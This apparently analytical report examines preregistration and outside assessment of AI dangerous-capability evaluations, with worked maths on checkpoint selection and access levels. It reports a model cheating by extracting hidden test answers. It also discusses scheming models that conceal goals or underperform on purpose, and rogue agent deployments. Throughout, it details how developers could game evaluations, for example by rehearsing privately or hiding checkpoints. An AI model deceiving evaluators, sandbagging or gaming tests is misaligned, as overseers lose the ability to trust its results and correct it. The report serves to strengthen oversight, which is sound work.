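*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 ordinary ones on similar topics from the same year. On average, 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Psychologists usually include a plan when they preregister, so this suggests that a detailed plan is not enough to curb selective reporting.

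The counting method may have hidden a difference in how often preregistered and ordinary studies reported positive results. The comparison included only results that matched a registered hypothesis in preregistered studies, but almost every result in ordinary studies, including minor ones that are probably less often positive. Preregistered studies did tend to be larger, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and were more likely to include a calculation of how many participants they needed (55% against 23%).

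Preregistration may also have had little effect because researchers didn't follow their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies with a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plan completely, and in nine, the authors disclosed none of their deviations.

More recent evidence from sports science is similar. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 articles published in 2024. Among studies with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 46% of preregistered studies (61 of 134) and 57% of others (608 of 1,072). However, in 93 of the 134 preregistered studies, the registration contained either no hypothesis or a different one from the published paper. Authors who register no hypothesis can still choose one to fit their results.

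### Accepting a study before its results exist

In a Registered Report, a journal decides whether to publish a study before the researchers collect any data. As *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) describes, the researchers submit their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan for peer review. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. They can make only minor changes, with the editor's approval, but they may add exploratory analyses at the end. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted it.

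Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared Registered Reports with 152 randomly chosen ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. This gap is much larger than any found for ordinary preregistration. There is good reason to expect this, because the journal can no longer reject a paper for a disappointing result and the authors gain little by p-hacking.

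The size of the gap partly reflects the method Scheel's team used. Van den Akker and colleagues point out that the team looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper and counted partial support as positive, which helps explain the very high figure for ordinary papers. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt.

Registered Reports have a less clear advantage over other preregistered studies when judged by effect size. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found an average correlation of 0.18 in 16 Registered Reports and 0.22 in 73 other preregistered studies. With so few Registered Reports, the difference could easily be due to chance.

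The parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced a similar format at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s, decades before *Cortex*. The journal covers research on claimed abilities such as seeing the future. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) compared the journal's papers published with and without this early review over 17 years. They found signs that the format helped reduce questionable research practices, but they call the evidence circumstantial because the comparison was retrospective and observational.

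*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (2022) describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports as more rigorous and no less novel or creative. These ratings address the worry that fixing everything in advance makes research dull or rigid.

Few researchers choose the format, though. *PLOS One* has published 62 articles in this format since 2020, according to *Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale* (2026). Over a slightly shorter period, it published 2,726 study protocols, which describe planned studies but don't go through the same two-stage review.

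### Who chooses to register

In most of these comparisons, researchers decided for themselves whether to register, which can make registration appear to help even when it doesn't. Suppose that registration has no effect and that half the researchers in a field are careful. The careful ones get positive results in 50% of their studies and the others in 70%. If 80% of the careful researchers register but only 20% of the others do, 54% of registered studies will be positive, compared with 66% of unregistered ones. This 12-point gap, about the size of the one in sports science, comes entirely from who registered.

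Self-selection can also hide a real benefit of registration. If researchers register mainly when they are confident of a positive result, registered studies will look no better than the rest even if registration prevents some p-hacking. A funder could measure the effect more reliably by randomly choosing which projects must register, but none of these studies assigned registration at random.

Brodeur and colleagues warn that results from researchers who volunteer may not hold if registration becomes compulsory. Researchers who write a detailed plan without having to are probably more willing than most to follow it. Others may do the minimum or register late. The American Economic Association's journals have required authors of field experiments to register since 2018, yet only 35% of the results in Brodeur's sample from these journals came from trials registered before they ended. The rule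 may not have covered some of the other trials, but it also set no deadline, so authors could register late.

### Applying these findings to AI tests

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, want AI research venues to require preregistration and argue that it has succeeded in other fields. The evidence of that success is stronger for strict forms of registration than for bare ones. Registered Reports require a detailed plan, an editor's approval of the plan and any later changes, and a publication decision that depends on following it. Because Registered Reports combine all three requirements, nobody can tell how much each contributes, but the other studies suggest that the requirements depend on one another. Detailed plans did little when psychologists ignored them, and the editors in the COMPare study could have insisted on corrections but often chose not to.

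A comparable arrangement for dangerous capability evaluations would need an assessor who approves the plan, checks the finished test against it and can refuse to accept a rule-out. This would give the developer a reason to follow the plan, which a time stamp alone does not.

The small number of AI developers makes it harder to find out whether such an arrangement works. Suppose registration reduced the share of assessments that a model passes from 70% to 50%. Researchers would need about 93 registered and 93 unregistered assessments to have an 80% chance of detecting this. There would also be too few scores to look for a suspicious cluster just below a threshold, as Brodeur and colleagues did with thousands of results. But with so few developers, an assessor could check every plan closely, even if each one took much longer than the few hours that Goldacre's team spent on a trial.

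Confidentiality makes those checks harder. Goldacre and colleagues worked from public documents and didn't need the investigators' permission. An assessor checking a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities would have to see the confidential annex and the test logs, and might depend on the developer for access. Outsiders may not know that the test took place.

A drug normally stays the same throughout a trial, but an AI developer may replace the checkpoint while testing is under way. Some departures from the plan will therefore be unavoidable, and a developer could use them to excuse avoidable ones. Journal-style review would also be too slow. The preregistered papers in van den Akker's sample spent an average of 258 days in review, while some assessments of AI models take only days or weeks. An assessor would probably have to approve a standard plan in advance and reuse it for several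 models.

Developers can also have the opposite incentive to medical researchers, who usually hope to find an effect and so are worse off if a careless trial misses one. A developer that hopes to find no dangerous capability benefits from careless elicitation. Naming the outcome in advance, which is the main purpose of a trial registry, would not prevent careless elicitation unless the plan also required a minimum effort.

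## What happened when AI evaluations were registered before they were run?

Few researchers have registered a plan for testing AI models and then reported how the test went. None had a model release at stake or tested for dangerous capabilities, so their studies do not show how a developer under commercial pressure would behave. The studies are more useful for showing what can go wrong even when researchers are willing to admit departing from their plan.

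### The largest registered study

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether a model's safety scores change when it runs inside agent software instead of answering questions directly. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each answered up to 2,617 questions on social bias, common misconceptions, which requests to refuse, and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to think). Gringras put every question to the models directly and through three kinds of agent software, which gave 60,112 scored answers after exclusions.

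The registered plan set the hypotheses, the scoring and a margin of two percentage points within which a difference would count as negligible. Two kinds of software each lowered the overall safety score by 0.8 points. Both drops were statistically significant, so without the margin a researcher could have presented them as evidence of harm. The third kind, which splits a question into parts and has the model answer each part separately, lowered the score by 7.3 points.

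This software usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split a question, so Gringras ran another experiment in which five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Questions about | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
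| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The percentages are the share of safe or correct answers. Part of each difference may come from the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data but labels the experiment exploratory because it was not in the original plan.

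The question format can also change which model ranks first. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in the multiple-choice version (57%, against 42% for Opus 4.6), but Opus 4.6 did best in the open-ended version (75% against 60%). The models scored lower on general knowledge questions when they were not given answer options. If the same is true of biological weapons questions, which Gringras did not test, a developer hoping for a low score would prefer the open-ended version.

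Gringras also listed 29 choices in the analysis that might affect the results, such as which model judges the answers, and planned to try between 1,000 and 2,000 combinations of them. The main check ended up covering 18 combinations of three choices, and an exploratory check covered 384 combinations of nine. The 7.3-point drop looks solid, since the third kind of software lowered safety significantly in all 18 combinations. The two smaller effects were significant in only 15 and 12. Much of the original list went untested, however, which suggests that the number of choices listed in a plan is a poor guide to how many the researcher will examine.

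### Departures and mistakes

Under the registered plan, an AI model would judge whether each answer was a refusal. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras used a keyword-matching program instead. The two methods agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Gringras later returned to the registered method and compared the two methods on five exploratory findings.

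Only one of the five findings stayed much the same. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated the other four. A 29-point drop found with keywords vanished, and a 14-point drop for one model became a rise of about 4 points. The keyword program had also found information leaking from 39% of the software's intermediate steps, whereas the AI judge found it in 4%. The plan had specified the better method all along, but time-stamping it did not ensure that the method was used. The time stamp did let Gringras and any reader compare the paper with the original plan.

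Registration can also preserve a mistake in the plan. The original plan included 500 questions meant to measure sycophancy, but they tested factual knowledge, with items such as "Does your model incorporate self-attention mechanism?" A model can answer that correctly without resisting any pressure from a user, so following the plan would have meant reporting knowledge about AI as a lack of sycophancy. Gringras noticed the problem after early data collection had begun, registered an addendum with 500 suitable questions, and kept the old ones as a comparison.

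A developer could abuse this kind of correction by claiming, after a worrying result, that the test measured the wrong thing. In Gringras's case, anyone can read the old questions and see that the reason is sound. Few people could check the same claim about a confidential set of biology questions, so an outside expert should read them before testing starts.

A second registered experiment departed further from its plan. Gringras had promised new questions, rules for excluding failed calls, and specific statistical tests. But all 600 questions also appeared in the main study, failed calls were not excluded, and Gringras did not run the tests. The paper discloses these changes and calls the results descriptive.

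Other problems had little to do with the plan. About 2,000 answers recorded as coming from Gemini 3 Pro came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gringras excluded them. In a small side comparison of commercial agent software, the scoring program sometimes mistook the word "I" for answer option I. This bug inflated the gap between two products to 48 points, and the gap fell to 15 points once Gringras fixed it. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw answers, after checks on alternative analyses had missed it. An assessor who only compares a developer's report with its plan would miss such errors.

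### Registering for the next model

A registered plan constrains researchers most when they cannot yet test it on the model they will use. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) applies this idea to research that uses language models for measurement, such as classifying documents. Researchers can normally reword a prompt until the model gives the result they want. Under the paper's protocol, they finalize their prompts using existing models, register them with a precise rule for which future models qualify, and then use the first qualifying model released. They cannot tune prompts on a model that is not yet available, and prompts that distort one model's answers often don't have the same effect on the next model.

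The team tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text in 100 peer reviews from 2020, which presumably contained none. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories, which should be the later one about half the time. The team tested 11 combinations of prompts and settings. It counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

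After running 14 existing models, the team registered its plan on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model was xAI's Grok 4.20, released six days later. Seven hacks had worked on the previous model, GPT 5.4, but six of them failed on Grok 4.20. The team then tested five later models: Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT 5.5 and Grok 4.3. Across all 20 models, 17 of 23 hacks in the review task (74%) and 32 of 44 in the diary task (73%) failed on the next model. Even when the team simulated a researcher who registers the most promising hack, at least 60% failed.

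In the published diary results, only about 24% of all valid combinations of model and settings crossed the 53% threshold, so one picked at random would fail about 76% of the time, close to the failure rate of the hacks. Tuning on the previous model therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage, which is the protocol's purpose. Many of these "hacks" may have been luck, since a model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time. In the review task, 26% of hacks also worked on the next model, compared with an overall success rate of about 12%, so tuning still helped somewhat.

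Waiting for a newer model is not enough unless the researcher also registers the evaluation beforehand. Five hacks worked on Grok 4.20 across the two tasks, but only one of them was among the seven that had worked on GPT 5.4. A researcher who waited for Grok 4.20 without registering could have searched for the other four.

The protocol would restrict an AI developer much less than it restricts most researchers, because the developer has access to its own model before release. xAI almost certainly had a working version of Grok 4.20 when the plan was registered, six days before the model came out. Settings chosen for an older model may also reveal less of what a new one can do, which would suit a developer hoping for a low score. A plan for a future model should therefore fix a minimum elicitation effort and a method for choosing prompts, rather than the prompts themselves.

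The rule for unusable results would have to change as well. In Thomas and colleagues' study, the researcher moves on to the next model if more than half of a model's answers are invalid, as happened with Gemini 3.5 Flash in the diary task. Under the same rule, a developer could skip assessing any model that refused often enough.

### A locked plan for a physics test

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used software to protect the plan from undisclosed edits. Zhang asked three models to work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds from everyday descriptions. In one world, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. Before each round, Zhang put the predictions, exact prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts into a file and recorded its hash. Whenever someone saved a change to the project, an automatic check recalculated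 the hash and blocked the change if the new hash differed from the recorded one. To correct the plan, Zhang had to issue a new version and leave the old one in place.

The project used Git, a system that keeps a history of changes to files. The owner of a Git project can set the dates in that history, so the lock is better evidence that nobody quietly changed the plan than that Zhang wrote it on the date shown. An outside time stamp would fix this. Zhang's software also checked the model's identifier after every call and stopped if it was wrong. A similar check might have caught Gringras's mix-up with Gemini earlier.

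Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, judged every answer. The plan required a human to settle disputed cases if the judges disagreed more than 25% of the time, which happened in all three worlds. The human agreed with the Anthropic judge in 10 of 12 disputed cases in one world but only 3 of 17 in another. Zhang describes preregistration as "a floor and not a ceiling" because a plan that registered either judge alone would have used a poor one in at least one world.

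The models passed 6 of 15 trials in each of the two easier worlds and none of 15 in the hardest. The results for the easier worlds come from a later round, for which Zhang added a paragraph to the prompt asking for the smallest possible set of rules, and this raised the pass rates. Zhang explains this, and the earlier version is still available.

Registration also kept a wrong prediction on the record. Zhang had predicted that models in the shrinking world would fail mostly by assuming that some hidden quantity, such as energy, was draining away. Only one of the eight failures at the first stage happened this way.

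### The problem of cheap trial runs

An AI developer can often run an evaluation in private over a weekend and then decide what to register, which a drug company cannot do with a trial. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) compares types of research by how much another attempt costs and how many defensible ways there are to run it. Experiments on people leave many choices open but are expensive to repeat. Ordinary AI benchmarks are cheap to repeat, but their questions and scoring are largely fixed. Experiments with AI agents are cheap to repeat and also leave many choices open.

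Vaccaro used anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, to show how much a researcher's choices can change a result. Nine models, three system prompts, five questions and a few other choices gave 2,430 versions of the same experiment. Some versions showed a stronger effect than is typical in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could report only three models that all showed human-like anchoring, and readers would think the result was robust.

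Many dangerous capability tests are cheap in the same way. Asking eight versions of a model 200 questions five times each produces 8,000 answers, which would cost $240 at three cents per answer. Tests in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with a model's help are much harder to rehearse because they need people and time.

We can estimate how much a private rehearsal raises the chance of passing with the earlier example, in which eight versions score 51 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and a model passes if it scores below 50. Suppose that half the variance in the scores comes from real differences between the versions and half from chance. The developer tests all eight once in private, registers a detailed plan for the lowest scorer, and then follows the plan exactly on a fresh test. The model passes about 66% of the time, compared with 37% for a version chosen at random.

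Vaccaro's template for registering experiments with AI agents requires researchers to report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested during development, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. They must also provide the full prompts and exact model versions, and confirm that data collection has not begun. If a researcher reports trying 15 prompts before registering one, readers can trust the result less without assuming misconduct.

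Vaccaro reports that the economist John Horton and colleagues have argued there is little point in registering an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that registration matters more when costs are low, because it is easier to search for a favourable result. Cheap experiments are also easy for others to repeat, which might expose a cherry-picked result. But outsiders usually can't repeat a dangerous capability test before release, because they have neither the model nor the questions.

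The template relies on honest answers. Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier. Confirming that data collection has not begun is also difficult for some developers, because they test their models repeatedly during training. A complete list of earlier runs on the model and closely related models would be more informative than this confirmation.

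### Making rehearsals harder

A developer could register its plan before training ends, when the final model does not yet exist. This helps only if it registers before testing any late checkpoint, because the scores of earlier checkpoints may give a good idea of how the final model will score. Outsiders would also need evidence of when training began and ended. Writing the plan earlier also makes it more likely that the test will turn out to be too easy or otherwise unsuitable.

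Vaccaro's template handles unsuitable tests with staged plans, which set in advance the conditions for changing the test. For instance, if accuracy in a pilot run exceeds 90%, the researcher switches to harder questions from a backup set. In a dangerous capability test, a high score may be a real warning, so a developer should not be able to replace it with a lower score from harder questions unless the plan also explains how to interpret the two together.

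An assessor can make the test harder to rehearse by withholding the questions until the developer has registered its plan. The developer could still practise on similar public questions and choose the version that did worst, but it would learn less about the final score. The assessor would also need a steady supply of new questions, because the developer may be able to record any that are run on its own computers.

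A complete log of test runs would show how much a developer had rehearsed, but even a careful researcher can struggle to keep one. Gringras had a second AI model check the first judge's work and saved 3,975 rows of results without the identifiers of the requests that produced them, so 905 rows could not be matched to a single request. A developer has the engineers to build a better system, but it also controls the computers and could run tests outside the log. An assessor would have to compare the log with independent records, such as those of the testing team's computing use.

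A plan could also discourage rehearsals by counting the highest score from any logged run, including trial runs. Extra runs could then never lower the counted score, so a developer would gain nothing by searching for a low one. The rule would cause some false alarms, because a long series of runs will eventually include an unusually high score by chance. It would also discourage thorough testing unless the plan set a minimum level of effort.

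## What changes when an outside assessor picks the checkpoint and settings?

A developer can privately test several versions of its model, choose the one that scores lowest, and then follow a registered plan exactly. It has much less to gain from this search if an outside assessor picks the version. The best evidence of how much such a search can change scores comes from commercial benchmarks, where developers want high scores instead of low ones.

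### Private versions on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and called Arena since January 2026, is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a rating that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers enter several unreleased versions, see their scores, and publish only the result they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, plus another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

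The team then tried the same thing by entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site they were identical. One copy received a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

These are only two pairs, and each rating was uncertain by about 20 points or more. But luck alone can produce a sizeable advantage. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, a developer that entered 27 identical copies would expect the best one to score about 21 points too high. Real differences between versions would add to this. Singh and colleagues simulated the total gain but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. Most of the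 team also worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The effect is still clearly upward, because the highest of several uncertain scores is on average higher than a typical one.

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and cited a rating of 1417 for an unreleased "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, as a reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter pointed out. In a response quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had customised this version to appeal to voters and should have made that clearer. The site published more than 2,000 of its contests and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version tended to give longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. An assessor who downloaded and tested the public model would have avoided this mismatch between the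 version rated and the version released.

The choice of version also matters for dangerous capabilities. The research group Epoch AI combined models' results on cybersecurity tests into a single index, which lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview twice. One entry is an early internal checkpoint. The other is a much stronger version from April, which Anthropic released to participants in Project Glasswing, its restricted cybersecurity programme. A tester who relied on the early checkpoint would have underestimated the model that those participants received, although Epoch AI does not suggest that anyone used that checkpoint to get a low score.

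### Four ways to choose a checkpoint

The obvious checkpoint to test is the final release candidate, since customers will get that version. The assessor then needs proof that the developer releases the same weights, but not a list of checkpoints. However, the developer may have made several candidates and submitted the one with the lowest score. The candidate may also change during the assessment. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that this change can be significant over 20 days, so the assessor may end up with a version too different from the released one.

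A long gap between testing and release creates the same difficulty. METR (2026) published observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 that dated from 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. The observations were of a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early".

Alternatively, the assessor could run a quick test of general ability on many checkpoints and fully assess the one that does best. UK AISI suggests a similar method for deciding when to test, in which developers run general benchmarks during training and look more closely once a model beats the previous best. This works if dangerous capabilities rise with general ability. But it could miss a checkpoint that the developer had trained further on virology, because that checkpoint might be no better than the others at mathematics or programming.

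With a random draw, the developer first commits to a complete list of checkpoints, for instance by publishing a hash of the list. A public source of randomness then determines which ones the assessor tests, so neither side can steer the choice. The assessor doesn't need a theory about which checkpoints are most likely to be dangerous, but it also can't use any knowledge it has about them.

The assessor could also test several checkpoints and count only the highest score for dangerous capability. A developer would then gain nothing by producing extra versions in the hope that one scores low. This would cause more false alarms, though. Suppose eight versions each have a true score of 47, a version must score below 50 to pass, and each measurement varies randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single version would pass 84% of the time, but all eight would pass only 25% of the time.

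The assessor can avoid most of these false alarms by retesting the highest scorer on fresh questions and basing the decision on the second score alone. The eight versions in the example would then pass 84% of the time again. If the highest scorer is more capable than the rest, its second score will probably be high too.

### A draw from 200 checkpoints

Suppose a developer saved 200 checkpoints during training and 10 of them exceed the capability threshold. The assessor can afford to test 20, and its test always recognises a dangerous checkpoint. The chance that a random draw misses all ten is

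C(190, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 0.34,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The draw therefore finds at least one dangerous checkpoint about 66% of the time. To reach 95%, the assessor would have to test 51 checkpoints, and if only one of the 200 were dangerous, a draw of 20 would find it just 10% of the time.

The assessor can often do better by using what it knows about training. Models usually become more capable as training proceeds, so the dangerous checkpoints are likely to be consecutive and may well be the last ones. The table gives the chance of finding at least one dangerous checkpoint for three methods of choosing which to test and three possible arrangements of the dangerous ones.

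| Checkpoints tested | Dangerous ones scattered at random | Ten in a row in mid-training | The last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 drawn at random | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Every tenth, from a random starting point | 66% | 100% | 100% |

Testing every tenth checkpoint takes the same effort as the random draw and never does worse in these cases, because any ten consecutive checkpoints include one that is tested. The assessor should still choose the starting point at random, or the developer would know in advance which checkpoints will be skipped.

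A cheap proxy test improves on the random draw if it selects dangerous checkpoints more often than chance would. In a random draw, each dangerous checkpoint has a 10% chance of being among the 20. If the proxy raises this to 40%, and the chances are independent, the assessor finds at least one about 99% of the time. If a misleading proxy lowers the chance to 2%, the assessor finds at least one only 18% of the time. An assessor unsure about its proxy could use it to choose ten checkpoints and choose the other ten at random.

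All these figures hold only if the assessor's test always detects a dangerous checkpoint. If it detects one only half the time, the random draw succeeds about 40% of the time instead of 66%.

No method works if the developer leaves all the dangerous checkpoints off the list. Omitting five of the ten lowers the random draw's chance of including a dangerous checkpoint from 66% to 42%, and omitting all ten lowers it to zero. The assessor also can't run a proxy test on a checkpoint it doesn't know about. A hash commitment doesn't help, because it proves only that the list hasn't changed, not that it was complete.

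An assessor can look for missing checkpoints by comparing the developer's list with storage records and with the computing time used in training. Training software usually saves checkpoints at regular intervals, so a gap would be noticeable. Versions made by further training are harder to trace, because a developer can easily produce dozens from one checkpoint. A standard could discourage omissions by allowing a developer to release only listed versions, but the developer could still use an unlisted version internally.

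### Choosing the settings

The assessor should choose settings differently from checkpoints, by searching for the combination of prompts, tools and computing budget that scores highest on practice questions. Most combinations bring out less than the model can do, so a random draw would usually produce a score too low to be informative. Random draws are still useful for checking the developer's work. For example, the assessor could rerun a few randomly chosen combinations from the developer's log and see whether the scores match.

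Tools and agent software can considerably change how a model performs with the same weights. Developers often know best which software suits their model. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding software. An assessor can start from such a guide and add its own tools, so that the results suffer less if the developer has recommended a weak set-up.

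METR believes that the prompts in agent software can also affect how often a model cheats. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. If an assessor counts every cheating attempt as a failure, a developer hoping for a low score could benefit from prompts that encourage cheating.

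The computing budget determines how long a model can work and how many attempts it gets. A customer account often limits the number of requests, which may leave the assessor with too few answers for a reliable result. The assessor should base the budget on what a determined attacker could afford, and also test a larger one to see whether the score keeps rising.

An assessor that controls sampling decides how the program picks each token, or piece of text, from the possibilities the model has ranked. Seeing the probabilities can be even more useful. If a model gives a correct answer 2% of the time, an assessor that asks five times will miss it about 90% of the time. If the answer is short, an assessor that can see the probabilities can estimate the 2% directly.

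Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on chosen examples. It can bring out abilities that the assessor's prompts miss, and it matters most when users can fine-tune the model themselves. However, if the assessor uses too many examples from the dangerous field, fine-tuning may add new abilities rather than reveal existing ones.

With a helpful-only version, the assessor doesn't have to work around refusals. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5 to test how well the model can plan and run a covert influence campaign. Anthropic reports that this version performed better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. The assessor should also test the ordinary version and confirm that both come from the same checkpoint.

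### What each level of access allows

An assessor can choose only among the options the developer makes available. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access (AL1), the assessor sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access (AL2) adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access (AL3) lets the assessor inspect and change them freely.

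| Level | What the assessor can choose or see | What the developer discloses about settings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Checkpoints, helpful-only versions, safety filters on or off, the model's written reasoning | System prompt, tools and permissions | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tuning on the assessor's own data, the sampling method, token probabilities | Also sampling settings and a detailed description of the developer's tests | At least 20 business days |
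| AL3, white-box | Also internal activity, with the ability to change it, and fine-tuning with a custom training objective | Also the design of the agent software and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

In principle, even an assessor with AL1 access can choose between checkpoints. But Charnock and colleagues do not specify who decides which checkpoints to make available, and none of their levels requires a complete list of checkpoints. A developer could satisfy this part of AL1 by offering three checkpoints it had selected itself.

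The levels reflect the team's reading of the European Union's code of practice, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. The team considers AL1 the minimum under the code and thinks the leading developers could provide AL2 today, since companies have already offered outsiders fine-tuning, token probabilities and some control over sampling. As of January 2026, it had found no case of an outside assessor trying white-box methods on a proprietary model.

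Assessors often get less time than any of the levels allows. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. More recently, METR (2026) had ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5. METR did not intend that evaluation to verify whether Anthropic had complied with a specific threshold, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an independent rule-out.

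The access OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol covered much of AL1. METR could use the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safety restrictions, and could read the model's unedited reasoning. The list of what OpenAI provided includes no earlier checkpoints, so METR could vary the settings but apparently had little choice of which stage of training to test.

### Asking for the most capable internal model

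An assessor can also ask for a company's most capable model, whether or not the company plans to release it. METR did this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

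Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about capabilities, internal use and the pace of progress. Asking for the most capable models leaves a developer less room to choose than asking for a release candidate. It also covers models that a company uses for its own work but may never sell. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of whole companies as much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than testing a single model at release.

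METR appears to have had limited ability to verify that it got the most capable models. The report's executive summary describes what the companies provided but no procedure for checking that they had nothing stronger. METR could compare the models with the companies' answers and with public models, which would probably have exposed a very weak substitute, but a model a few months behind the best would have been much harder to notice.

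A request for the "most capable" model is also open to interpretation. One model may be best at hacking and another at biology, and a half-trained model may outperform the finished ones on some tasks. If the company decides what "most capable" means, it keeps some of the discretion the request was supposed to remove. An assessor could reduce that discretion by asking for the top scorer on each of several named tests, along with the scores of every model the company considered.

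METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information, so a company with something to hide could have left instead of lying. METR also considered its working relationships with the companies when deciding which redactions to challenge.

Closer access would make hidden models easier to find. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Someone with that access might come across a hidden model in internal tools or hear colleagues discuss it. But readers outside the company would still depend on METR's word. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted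 most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Testing before training ends

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint comes too late to detect some problems. Apollo, which tests AI models, is mainly concerned about scheming, where an AI pursues goals its developers don't want while hiding its intentions or abilities from them.

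If a scheming model misbehaves only when nobody can catch it, tests of its behaviour will look reassuring. If its reasoning is also hard to interpret, assessors can't work out what it would do in other situations. When both are true, assessors can learn little from the final checkpoint, but an earlier one might still show the problem openly, before further training teaches the model to conceal it.

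Apollo distinguishes two ways to test earlier checkpoints. The assessor can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or the developer can let the assessor use the checkpoints directly. Apollo considers direct access strictly more useful because the assessor can follow up on odd results. Direct access also limits the developer's discretion more, since a developer that runs the tests itself can choose which results to return.

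The case for testing earlier checkpoints is weaker for dangerous capabilities than for scheming. Knowledge of virology usually survives further training, so the final model or its helpful-only version will normally reveal as much as an earlier checkpoint. But testing earlier checkpoints helps if later training has taught the model to refuse or to underperform on purpose. If an earlier checkpoint scores much higher than the final one, the assessor has reason to investigate. Earlier testing also matters if the developer starts using the model internally long before release.

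Apollo also proposes that developers record what they did during training, including the points where they went back to an earlier checkpoint and started a new branch. The record is meant to show whether repeated fixes have trained away only the visible signs of misbehaviour. An assessor choosing checkpoints could also use it to find branches the developer had left off its list.

Apollo Research acknowledges that it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in practice, which makes it hard to know how to test for one. It also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption.

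### What outside selection costs

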